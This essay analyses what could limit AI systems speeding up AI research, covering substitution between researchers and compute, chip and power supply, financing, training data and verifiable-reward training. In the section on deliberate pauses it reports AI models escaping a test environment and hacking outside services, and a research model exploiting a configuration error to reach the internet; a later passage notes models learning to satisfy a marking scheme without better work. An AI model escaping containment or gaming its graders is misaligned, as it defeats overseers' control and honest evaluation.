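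The limits also depend on the weight γ, which equals compute's initial share of the research budget if a laboratory spends its money efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. If compute made up the other two thirds, the limits at σ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 would fall to 1.5, 2.6 and 5.1. Progress would speed up by less than research effort does because of duplicated work.

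These limits apply to the pace of research, not to how capable AI can become, but they change the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, a return to research above 1 is still enough. At σ = 1 with equal weights, the return must be above 2. Of the five software estimates by Erdil and colleagues, only the one for SAT solvers is that high. If σ is below 1, acceleration can last only if ideas get easier to find as research advances, and then even a fixed human staff could keep progress accelerating. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

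Growth could still accelerate for a while before it nears the limit. According to an Epoch AI argument quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the length of that period depends on σ. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it cited a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. At that value, any acceleration would eventually fade, but the manufacturing estimate is a weak guide to AI because people in a factory can't redesign their work as freely as researchers can.

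### Estimating σ from wages and prices

Prices give one way to measure σ directly. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher, and σ is the strength of that response:

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. Compute per researcher then rises about threefold if σ is 0.5, tenfold if it is 1 and a hundredfold if it is 2.

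Whitfill and Wu applied this to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from cloud rental rates. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute.

A second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Such an experiment gets more expensive as the models grow, even if each unit of compute gets cheaper. The relevant input is then the ratio of research compute to training compute, which is roughly the number of full-size experiments a laboratory can run. In this version σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add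 nothing without extra experiments.

| Data used | σ, plain compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The choice between the two versions matters far more than the choice of data. We can't tell from the data which version is right, because they include no independent figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was a third of its training spending, and they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, and once the second version controls for training compute, only staff numbers vary. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

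The ratio has probably changed over time, which matters because a wrong but constant ratio would only change the constant in the equation. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

The plain version has a different weakness, because laboratories may have bought more compute per researcher when larger models turned out to work, and might have done so even at the old prices. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the plain version were correct, controlling for training compute should have left σ unchanged, but it removed the whole effect. The estimate of 0.89 is also below 1, which formally implies a limit, although with equal weights that limit would still allow more than a 300-fold increase in research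 effort.

Neither number is very useful as a forecast, but the useful result is that the answer depends on whether researchers need large experiments or just some experiments.

### When small experiments are not enough

A shortage of chips would matter mainly because small experiments don't always predict what happens at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. At those rates, five years of the same research would make small models about 8 times as efficient and the largest about 98 times. A researcher who could run only small models would see about a thirteenth of the gain, and might discard an idea that was valuable mainly at scale.

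Small experiments may still find such ideas. If a method's benefit grows with scale, the growth may already be visible across a series of small runs. Small runs are unreliable when that trend is weaker than the noise, or when a method works well up to a certain size and then fails.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the concern that experimental compute could hold up the whole loop if it and AI capability are strong complements, meaning that σ is well below 1. The price data were inconclusive about whether this is true of AI research.

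OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It also reports that in August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced model, for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. The researchers evidently had other work waiting for the chips. A queue of experiments shows that more compute would be useful, but not how useful, because the experiments at the back may be worth much less than those at the front.

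### Getting more from the same chips

Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labour could get much more out of limited compute by designing better experiments, removing subtle bugs before a run starts and stopping unpromising runs early. They guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed their uncertainty. If we treat that range as the limit with unlimited labour, and give labour and compute equal weights, σ is between 0.5 and about 0.8. So compute may eventually limit progress even if better planning brings the large gains these researchers expect.

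Better choice of experiments may increase what the same chips can achieve only up to a point. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, perfect judgement about which one to run would make the chips ten times as productive, and further thought about the choice could add nothing. Research as a whole could still gain more than tenfold, because better ideas could make each successful experiment worth more.

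AI might also find smaller experiments that can stand in for large ones. If a laboratory can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model and show that it doesn't change the condition for an explosion as long as it stays fixed. People already extrapolate from small runs, so to make a difference AI would have to keep getting better at it. Each improvement would have the same effect as adding chips.

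The contest to train NanoGPT quickly, in which contestants use a single machine with eight chips, gives this idea some support. Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that almost all the algorithmic gains came from reducing the computation needed, with better use of the hardware playing a minor role. Useful discoveries about training are therefore possible with very little compute. However, the scale-dependence that Gundlach and colleagues reported is a reason to doubt that these discoveries carry over to models many thousands of times larger.

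At first, more efficient code seems to remove the bottleneck. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Because both inputs double, research effort also doubles, whatever the value of σ.

The reasoning fails if experiments have to keep up with the frontier. A laboratory normally uses better algorithms to train a better model on the same chips, so an experiment at the scale of that model takes as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu make this point when they define their second version. Better algorithms raise effective research compute and effective training compute in the same proportion, so the ratio between them does not change. A laboratory could avoid this by testing ideas on models behind the frontier, but then it is relying on proxies again.

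AI systems have already made training and running AI models more efficient. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model improved the software that serves OpenAI's models in several ways. These gains free chips, but OpenAI also says that demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity, so the freed chips may go to customers rather than to researchers.

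The last argument is that AI researchers made steady progress in the early 2010s with a tiny fraction of today's compute, which seems hard to explain if experiments are essential. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory then had a hundredth of today's labour and a ten-thousandth of today's compute. With equal weights, its research effort would have been about a 5,000th of today's if σ is 0.5 and a 1,000th if σ is 1. A modest difference in how easy ideas were to find could offset that fivefold gap, so the history of progress is weak evidence for either value of σ.

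The history is also compatible with a strong need for frontier experiments. Even with few chips, researchers could run many full-size experiments because the leading models of the time were small. If AI labour multiplies while the total number of chips stays fixed, the number of full-size experiments stays fixed too, and there is no past example of that.

### AI researchers on the same chips

Automated researchers also run on chips that could be running experiments. The hundredfold rise mentioned earlier in the share of research compute that runs coding models comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of that model family. OpenAI does not give the share itself, but it must have started at 1 per cent or less, since a share can't exceed 100 per cent. If it started above 0.01 per cent, another hundredfold rise is impossible. OpenAI also says that such adoption figures "do not measure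 research progress on their own".

OpenAI says that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Willison (2026) reads the company's chart as showing almost nothing in February and about $150 in June. Epoch AI gives $2 an hour as the usual rate for renting an Nvidia H100 chip, so $600 would rent about 12 chips for a full day. The inference probably takes fewer chips than that, because customer prices normally include a margin.

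How a laboratory should divide its chips between AI researchers and experiments depends on σ. Suppose that AI labour and experiments carry equal weight and that the best split at first is half and half. AI then becomes efficient enough for each chip to run 100 times as many researchers. If σ is 2, the laboratory should now give 99 per cent of its chips to AI researchers. If σ is 0.5, it should give them only 9 per cent, because AI labour is now plentiful relative to experiments. Research effort in this second case rises 3.3-fold, partly because most of the chips that used to run researchers now run experiments.

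The *Compute Forecast* published with the AI 2027 scenario projects that a leading company will split its compute in roughly this second way, with 5 to 10 per cent for running AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments. These figures are the forecasters' expectations, not evidence about σ.

OpenAI's hundredfold increase does not clearly favour a high σ, because a laboratory would also shift chips towards AI labour at a low σ if the models had just become good enough to do the work, which seems to have happened in 2026. The share would be more informative in a period when models got cheaper to run without learning to do new tasks.

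Tadepalli examines a limit that would apply even if experiments used no compute. In his model, chips can run only a limited number of automated researchers, and as AI learns to do more kinds of task, the same chips have to cover more of them. With 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 3,000 more, total capacity reaches 4,000 once AI can do three quarters of the tasks. After that, automating the remaining tasks adds no capacity without more chips or more efficient models.

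OpenAI's research staff were close to that ratio in August, with 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. However, an agent does not necessarily get as much done in a day as a person does, and people still chose the research priorities.

### Trials that vary labour and compute

The obvious way to measure σ is to randomly give some teams more staff, some more compute and some both, then compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues called for such a trial in September 2026. Because it would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. No laboratory appears to have published such a trial yet.

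According to OpenAI's records, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as the use of coding agents rose. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly, so the records don't separate the effects of the two.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a more controlled test. Eighteen AI models made 153 attempts to speed up NanoGPT's training, each with eight chips and up to eight days. This varies the quality of the researcher at a fixed rate of compute. Measuring σ would also require varying the compute, for example by repeating the attempts with one chip and with 64 chips.

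METR (2026) uses the same task to define an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. The budget covers labour, the cost of running the agents and the compute for their experiments. This total is useful for comparing people with AI, but it doesn't show whether an extra dollar would do more if spent on thinking or on experiments.

Judging by the table of limits, such a trial should increase labour by much more than tenfold. Ten times the labour would raise research effort 2.4-fold at σ = 0.7 and 3.2-fold at σ = 1, a difference that noise could easily hide in a sample of a few dozen projects. A thousand times the labour would raise it 4.5-fold and 32-fold, respectively. A company can't hire a thousand times as many people, but it can run a thousand times as many agents on one small project while holding the chips for experiments constant.

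## Chips, electricity, money and deliberate pauses

A laboratory that is short of chips for experiments can try to buy more, but how many it gets depends on memory makers, power companies and lenders, and lately also on what the laboratory considers safe to run. Better algorithms do little to get a power line built faster, so these outside inputs limit how quickly AI can speed up AI research.

### How fast the chips are arriving

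Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but its latest figures are lower. Its running list of findings, *AI chips*, gives growth of 2.6-fold in a year as of November 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

These figures are consistent because growth in the stock of chips moves towards growth in sales over time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, so buyers added about 13 million that year. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will grow 2.7-fold. If additions grow 2.5-fold again the next year, the stock will grow 2.6-fold. The 3.3-fold average is due in large part to a surge in sales in 2023.

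These figures are imprecise. Most of the 90 per cent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the count includes delivered chips not yet installed in a data centre. Counting raw operations may also understate how many automated researchers the chips could run. Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, rose 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold in the same year.

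The compute used to train leading language models has grown faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four to six. That estimate is hard to update because there is little data on closed models after early 2025. A single company's total computing power is easier to track. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly fourfold growth a year.

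A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only if the company takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will hold about 80 per cent within five years. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year instead, they will reach that share in a little over three years. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the world's.

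### How much of the world economy

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Epoch AI puts their longer-run growth at about 70 per cent a year, so a fair estimate of the current pace is 77 per cent, halfway between the two rates.

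The table shows how long this spending, starting from $730 billion in 2026, would take to reach a given share of world output. It assumes world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Share of world output | Spending grows 77% a year | Spending grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 2% | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 4.0 years | 7.3 years |

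If their spending kept growing at 77 per cent a year, the four companies would be spending 5 per cent of world output by 2030 and more than all of it before 2037. At the slower rate, they would reach 5 per cent only about three years later. Other companies build data centres too, and Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Starting from that total makes every date earlier, by about seven months at the faster rate and 13 months at the slower one.

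Spending could physically exceed five per cent of world output, and countries have spent more than that on wars. But someone has to finance it, and some forecasters already expect spending to grow more slowly. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That is 59 per cent more than the four companies' 2026 plans, though the true increase is smaller if the estimate covers additional companies.

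Maintaining fourfold annual growth in compute would be much more expensive. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar improved by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, so spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, or about 13 per cent of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

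### Whether AI can pay for its own chips

The main reply is that AI earns money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their models, where higher economic output pays for more compute, which may relieve a bottleneck.

Anthropic is the best example so far. In November 2025 it announced $50 billion of investment in computing infrastructure, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion that investors then lent for the buildout. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic, and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue had passed $47 billion a year. Its spending on compute was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so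 revenue on that scale could cover it.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because a laboratory doesn't need the cash in hand if lenders trust its future payments. But lenders trusted Anthropic partly because larger companies backed it. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, guarantees most of the repayment on $30 billion of the chip debt. Investors charged 8.5 per cent interest on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee and ranks behind the rest for repayment, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest guaranteed portion. This is good evidence that suppliers will back a fast-growing customer, but weaker evidence that lenders will take the risk alone.

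The larger companies are also running short of cash. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon at minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. The four big spenders lost about $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. A lack of cloud customers was not the cause, since Google's cloud revenue had doubled and Amazon's had grown by 39 per cent, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

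Demand seems likely to hold up for a while. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites a rough estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The price of an hour on an AI chip had already risen by about 30 per cent by May. Higher prices help chip owners finance more chips, but a laboratory's research budget then buys fewer experiments.

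Revenue has to grow about as fast as spending on chips to keep paying for them. If Anthropic's compute bill keeps quadrupling each year, it will reach about $160 billion a year in late 2027 and $640 billion in late 2028. A fivefold rise in revenue within half a year makes $160 billion conceivable, but $640 billion would require a far larger share of the world's economic activity to run through one company.

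### What money cannot hurry

A company with enough money still has to wait for parts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists three bottlenecks that have constrained chip production since 2023: advanced logic wafers, which carry the processors; high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two.

The components of AI chips differ in how much their supply to AI companies can grow without new factories. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. AI companies could therefore get up to eight times as much logic by outbidding the makers of phones and other computers, but only about a tenth more packaging and high-bandwidth memory by outbidding everyone else. Any larger increase in those two would require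 more production capacity, although memory makers can convert some lines that now make ordinary memory.

Packaging was the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Memory has mattered more since then. Its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 per cent at the start of 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025, while packaging's fell from 19 to 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI. A rising share doesn't prove a shortage, because newer chips may simply carry more memory.

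Installing finished chips takes much less time than preparing a site with enough electricity. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install them in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. A site needs a large grid connection, permits, electrical equipment and a builder, and Epoch AI describes developers who already have these as holding a scarce resource. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

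High electricity prices alone would not slow construction much. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even doubling the operating cost would add little to the total, so the date of the grid connection matters far more than the price of power. The connections also have to get larger. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the leading machine of 2030 will need two million chips and 9 gigawatts of power, almost five times the capacity of all the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

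A long lead time does not by itself lower the growth rate. If a factory takes three years to build and its owner starts three years early, the chips arrive on time. But when sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the owner must build for nearly 16 times today's sales. If sales then grow only fourfold over the three years, about three quarters of the factory's capacity sits idle. A cautious supplier therefore builds less, and if sales do keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the resulting shortage can last until the next round of factories opens.

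Lead times that keep getting longer reduce the growth rate. Suppose orders for computing hardware grow 2.6-fold a year, or tenfold in 2.4 years. If each tenfold increase in scale adds a year to the lead time, which is Epoch AI's best guess, deliveries take 3.4 years to rise tenfold, so they grow only about twofold a year.

### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what this would do to METR's time horizons. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency follows the Jones equation, but with experimental compute as the only research input. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the model settles down to:

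growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, and λ/β is the return to research. Slower growth in compute therefore slows the growth of the horizon both by making training runs smaller and by allowing fewer experiments. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so the horizon takes twice as long to double.

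Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms barely differ between sizes. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line. A single slope for both families explained about 91 per cent of the remaining variation, or 95 per cent after adjusting for how efficiently each model's training used its compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't call the evidence decisive, because the line bent slightly at the top and they tested only two families.

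They then used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, a time horizon of one month at 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability the delay is seven years, because the 80 per cent horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth has to happen after compute growth slows.

The table applies the same rule to spending. For illustration, it assumes that the time horizon doubles every four months when compute grows fourfold a year, and that chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year.

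| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 168% | 4.0-fold | 4.0 months |
| 77% | 2.6-fold | 5.7 months |
| 40% | 2.1-fold | 7.5 months |
| 0% | 1.5-fold | 13.9 months |

If spending stops growing, progress continues but slows to about one doubling every 14 months, so money is a friction on the growth rate here.

I doubt the ratio is as fixed as it is in the model. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. But METR's doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 amounts to 17-fold growth a year, while OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year. Either something other than compute, perhaps the arrival of reasoning models, accounts for the difference, or the faster growth in time horizon won't last.

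The model also leaves out the central question about automated research, which is whether AI labour can make up for missing chips. Researchers don't appear in the equation for algorithms, so neither human nor AI labour can substitute for chips in the model, and Whitfill and colleagues say that this rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. Their forecast shows what happens if compute is the bottleneck, but it doesn't test that assumption. In a later METR note about a paper they wrote with other economists, Whitfill and Cunningham write that they do not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including training compute, overwhelming.

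### Pauses that companies choose

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. When the post was published, the largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

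The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models restarted that day. The September pause was shorter than the one in August but may have disrupted research more, because halting internal inference also takes the best AI assistants away from the researchers.

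Suppose capability doubles every four months and a halt stops all progress. Each halt then causes a one-off delay. A two-week halt leaves capability about 8 per cent below its old path, an 11-day halt about 6 per cent, and both together 13 per cent.

The real loss could be smaller, since much of the research continued and people could use the time to plan better experiments. It could also be larger, because some work stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pauses slowed OpenAI, while its rivals could keep working.

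Regular pauses would lower the growth rate. The two halts totaled 25 days in a single quarter. If all work stopped for that many days every quarter, a four-month doubling time would become about five and a half months.

Simple arithmetic exaggerates the loss from a long pause. By that arithmetic, a year without progress would leave capability at an eighth of its expected level. But if the pause covered only training, factories would keep making chips, and at current growth rates the world would have 2.6 times as many at the end of the year as at the start. Companies would restart with larger training runs and a year's worth of untested ideas, so they could recover some of the lost progress. They could recover much less if the pause also stopped chip production.

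Safety work also takes up compute continuously. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors. If total compute is fixed, this leaves about 17 per cent less for the original work. While the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, that loss equals a little over two months of growth, so a steady overhead acts much like a one-off delay. The overhead would lower the growth rate if the number of chips stopped growing, or if each new generation of models needed proportionally more monitoring than the last.

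Cunningham and colleagues think political and regulatory constraints could also substantially slow deployment, even if AI becomes technically able to sustain its own acceleration. How much a law slows that acceleration depends on which step it delays. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to develop and a law requires a three-month review. If the review applies only to public release, customers get each model three months late, but the company can use it immediately to build the next one. If the review must come before any internal use, each generation takes nine months instead of six, and the growth rate falls by a third.

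## Training data and the checking of answers

To train a bigger model, a laboratory needs more training data as well as chips, power and money. Language models have mostly learned from text written by people, which grows far more slowly than the supply of chips. Web text grows by 3 per cent each year while pretraining compute quadruples, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

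### More compute, same data

A scaling law predicts how well a language model will do from its size and the amount of training data. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit and redid it with data from 240 of the training runs:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

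L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms as the loss that no model can remove because language is partly unpredictable, the loss due to the model being too small, and the loss due to limited data.

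For example, a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens has 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of compute. The second term is then 0.041 and the third is 0.037, so the loss is 0.078 above its floor of 1.817. The table shows how this excess changes as compute grows, either with all the extra compute going into a larger model or with model and data growing together.

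| Training compute | Excess loss, data fixed | Excess loss, data grow too |
|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| × 10 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| × 100 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| × 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| unlimited | 0.037 | 0 |

The first tenfold increase in compute works almost as well without new data as with it. After that, the returns without new data shrink quickly, and even unlimited compute can't get below 0.037. With enough new data, about 70 times the original compute would reach 0.037.

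These figures extrapolate far beyond DeepMind's largest runs, which used about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The limit is also uncertain, since the constants from another refit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), put it at 0.015 instead of 0.037. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues found that the penalty for limited data grows with model size, which a law with separate terms for size and data can't capture. Larger models may therefore gain even less from fixed data than the table suggests.

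### The forecast for public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast when language models would use up the stock of public human text. Their revised estimate, using data up to 2024, is between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

One estimate of the supply of training text starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages or 510 trillion tokens (95 per cent interval 130 to 2,100 trillion). It assumes that 10 to 40 per cent of web text is good enough to train on and that models can train on it several times, which makes the supply equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets at the time held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, they would grow 40-fold, to 400 trillion tokens, in a little over four years.

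Private text from social media and messaging apps might raise the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the shortage of training data by only about a year and a half. They also call training on such text a grave violation of users' privacy.

The forecast period has begun, but outsiders can't check whether the text is running out, because the leading laboratories rarely publish the size of their datasets. Progress seems to depend less on new text than it did. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 share a base model, so the improvement came entirely from training after pretraining. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product head at the data company Scale AI said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work,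 up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

None of this contradicts the forecast, which was about text. Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning would probably overcome the shortage.

### Making the same text go further

The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. The first few passes help, but Lovelace and colleagues found that further repetition eventually makes a model worse because it overfits, learning the particular text instead of patterns that carry over to new text. In one test, they had 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget. Under the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, the best setup was a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten passes. Under their own law, it was a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, and that model predicted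 new text better.

Kim and colleagues studied how well models could perform with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of training data. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved results further. They estimate that standard methods would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combined result, even with unlimited compute. In extra training on mathematics, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one did with 73 billion.

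If compute quadruples every year, the data for a compute-optimal model must double every year. Web text grows only 3 per cent a year, so the amount models learn from each token must grow about 1.9-fold a year to fill the gap. The 5.17-fold gain reported by Kim and colleagues covers about two and a half years. Xu and colleagues tested hiding random words in the training text, which is worth about 1.3 times as much data, or five months. Each gain can be used only once. Both results come from very small datasets, though Kim and colleagues project that theirs will hold at larger scales.

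Models can also write their own training text, and they can produce enough of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI alone was generating 100 billion words a day in 2024. Models that train repeatedly on model output tend to produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, but mixing in human text reduces the problem. Such synthetic data had shown the most promise where the output is easy to check, as in mathematics, programming and games.

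### Answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a laboratory gives the model a task, such as a bug to fix, and a program that tests the result. The model makes, say, 64 attempts, and the program marks each one as a pass or a fail. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. The model's own successes serve as the training data, so no person has to write a correct solution.

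The model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns little from a task if all 64 attempts fail or all succeed. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 47 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while one that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time has a 6 per cent chance. Tasks are therefore useful only within a range of difficulty, and a laboratory needs new ones as its models improve.

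These tasks cost money to build and to run. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that using a task once, with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, costs $480 at $15 per million tokens. If a laboratory uses each task five times, the cost rises to $2,400 per task, or $2.4 billion for a million tasks. Mechanize, itself a vendor of such tasks, concludes that laboratories should spend heavily on good ones because poor ones waste compute.

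The tasks run inside training environments, simulated workplaces such as a copy of a shopping site. A copied website often costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is a lot for data, but only about a fortieth of Anthropic's yearly spending on compute by the third quarter of 2026.

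For some work, no program exists to check the answers. To train a model to make good slides, a vendor may build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write a detailed marking scheme, according to ChinaTalk. If an expert took ten minutes to mark each attempt by hand, one round of 64 attempts would take almost 11 hours. A marking scheme is much quicker to apply, but the model may learn to satisfy the scheme without making better slides. Even an expert may have to wait months to find out whether a business plan or a new line of research was any good.

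AI can be slow to learn a task even when the results are easy to check. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that this has happened with ordinary websites, where it is easy to see whether an order went through, because a task must also be "grindable". A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a piece of software, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Copies of websites solve this, but making them takes a good deal of human labour.

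### How uneven the gains are

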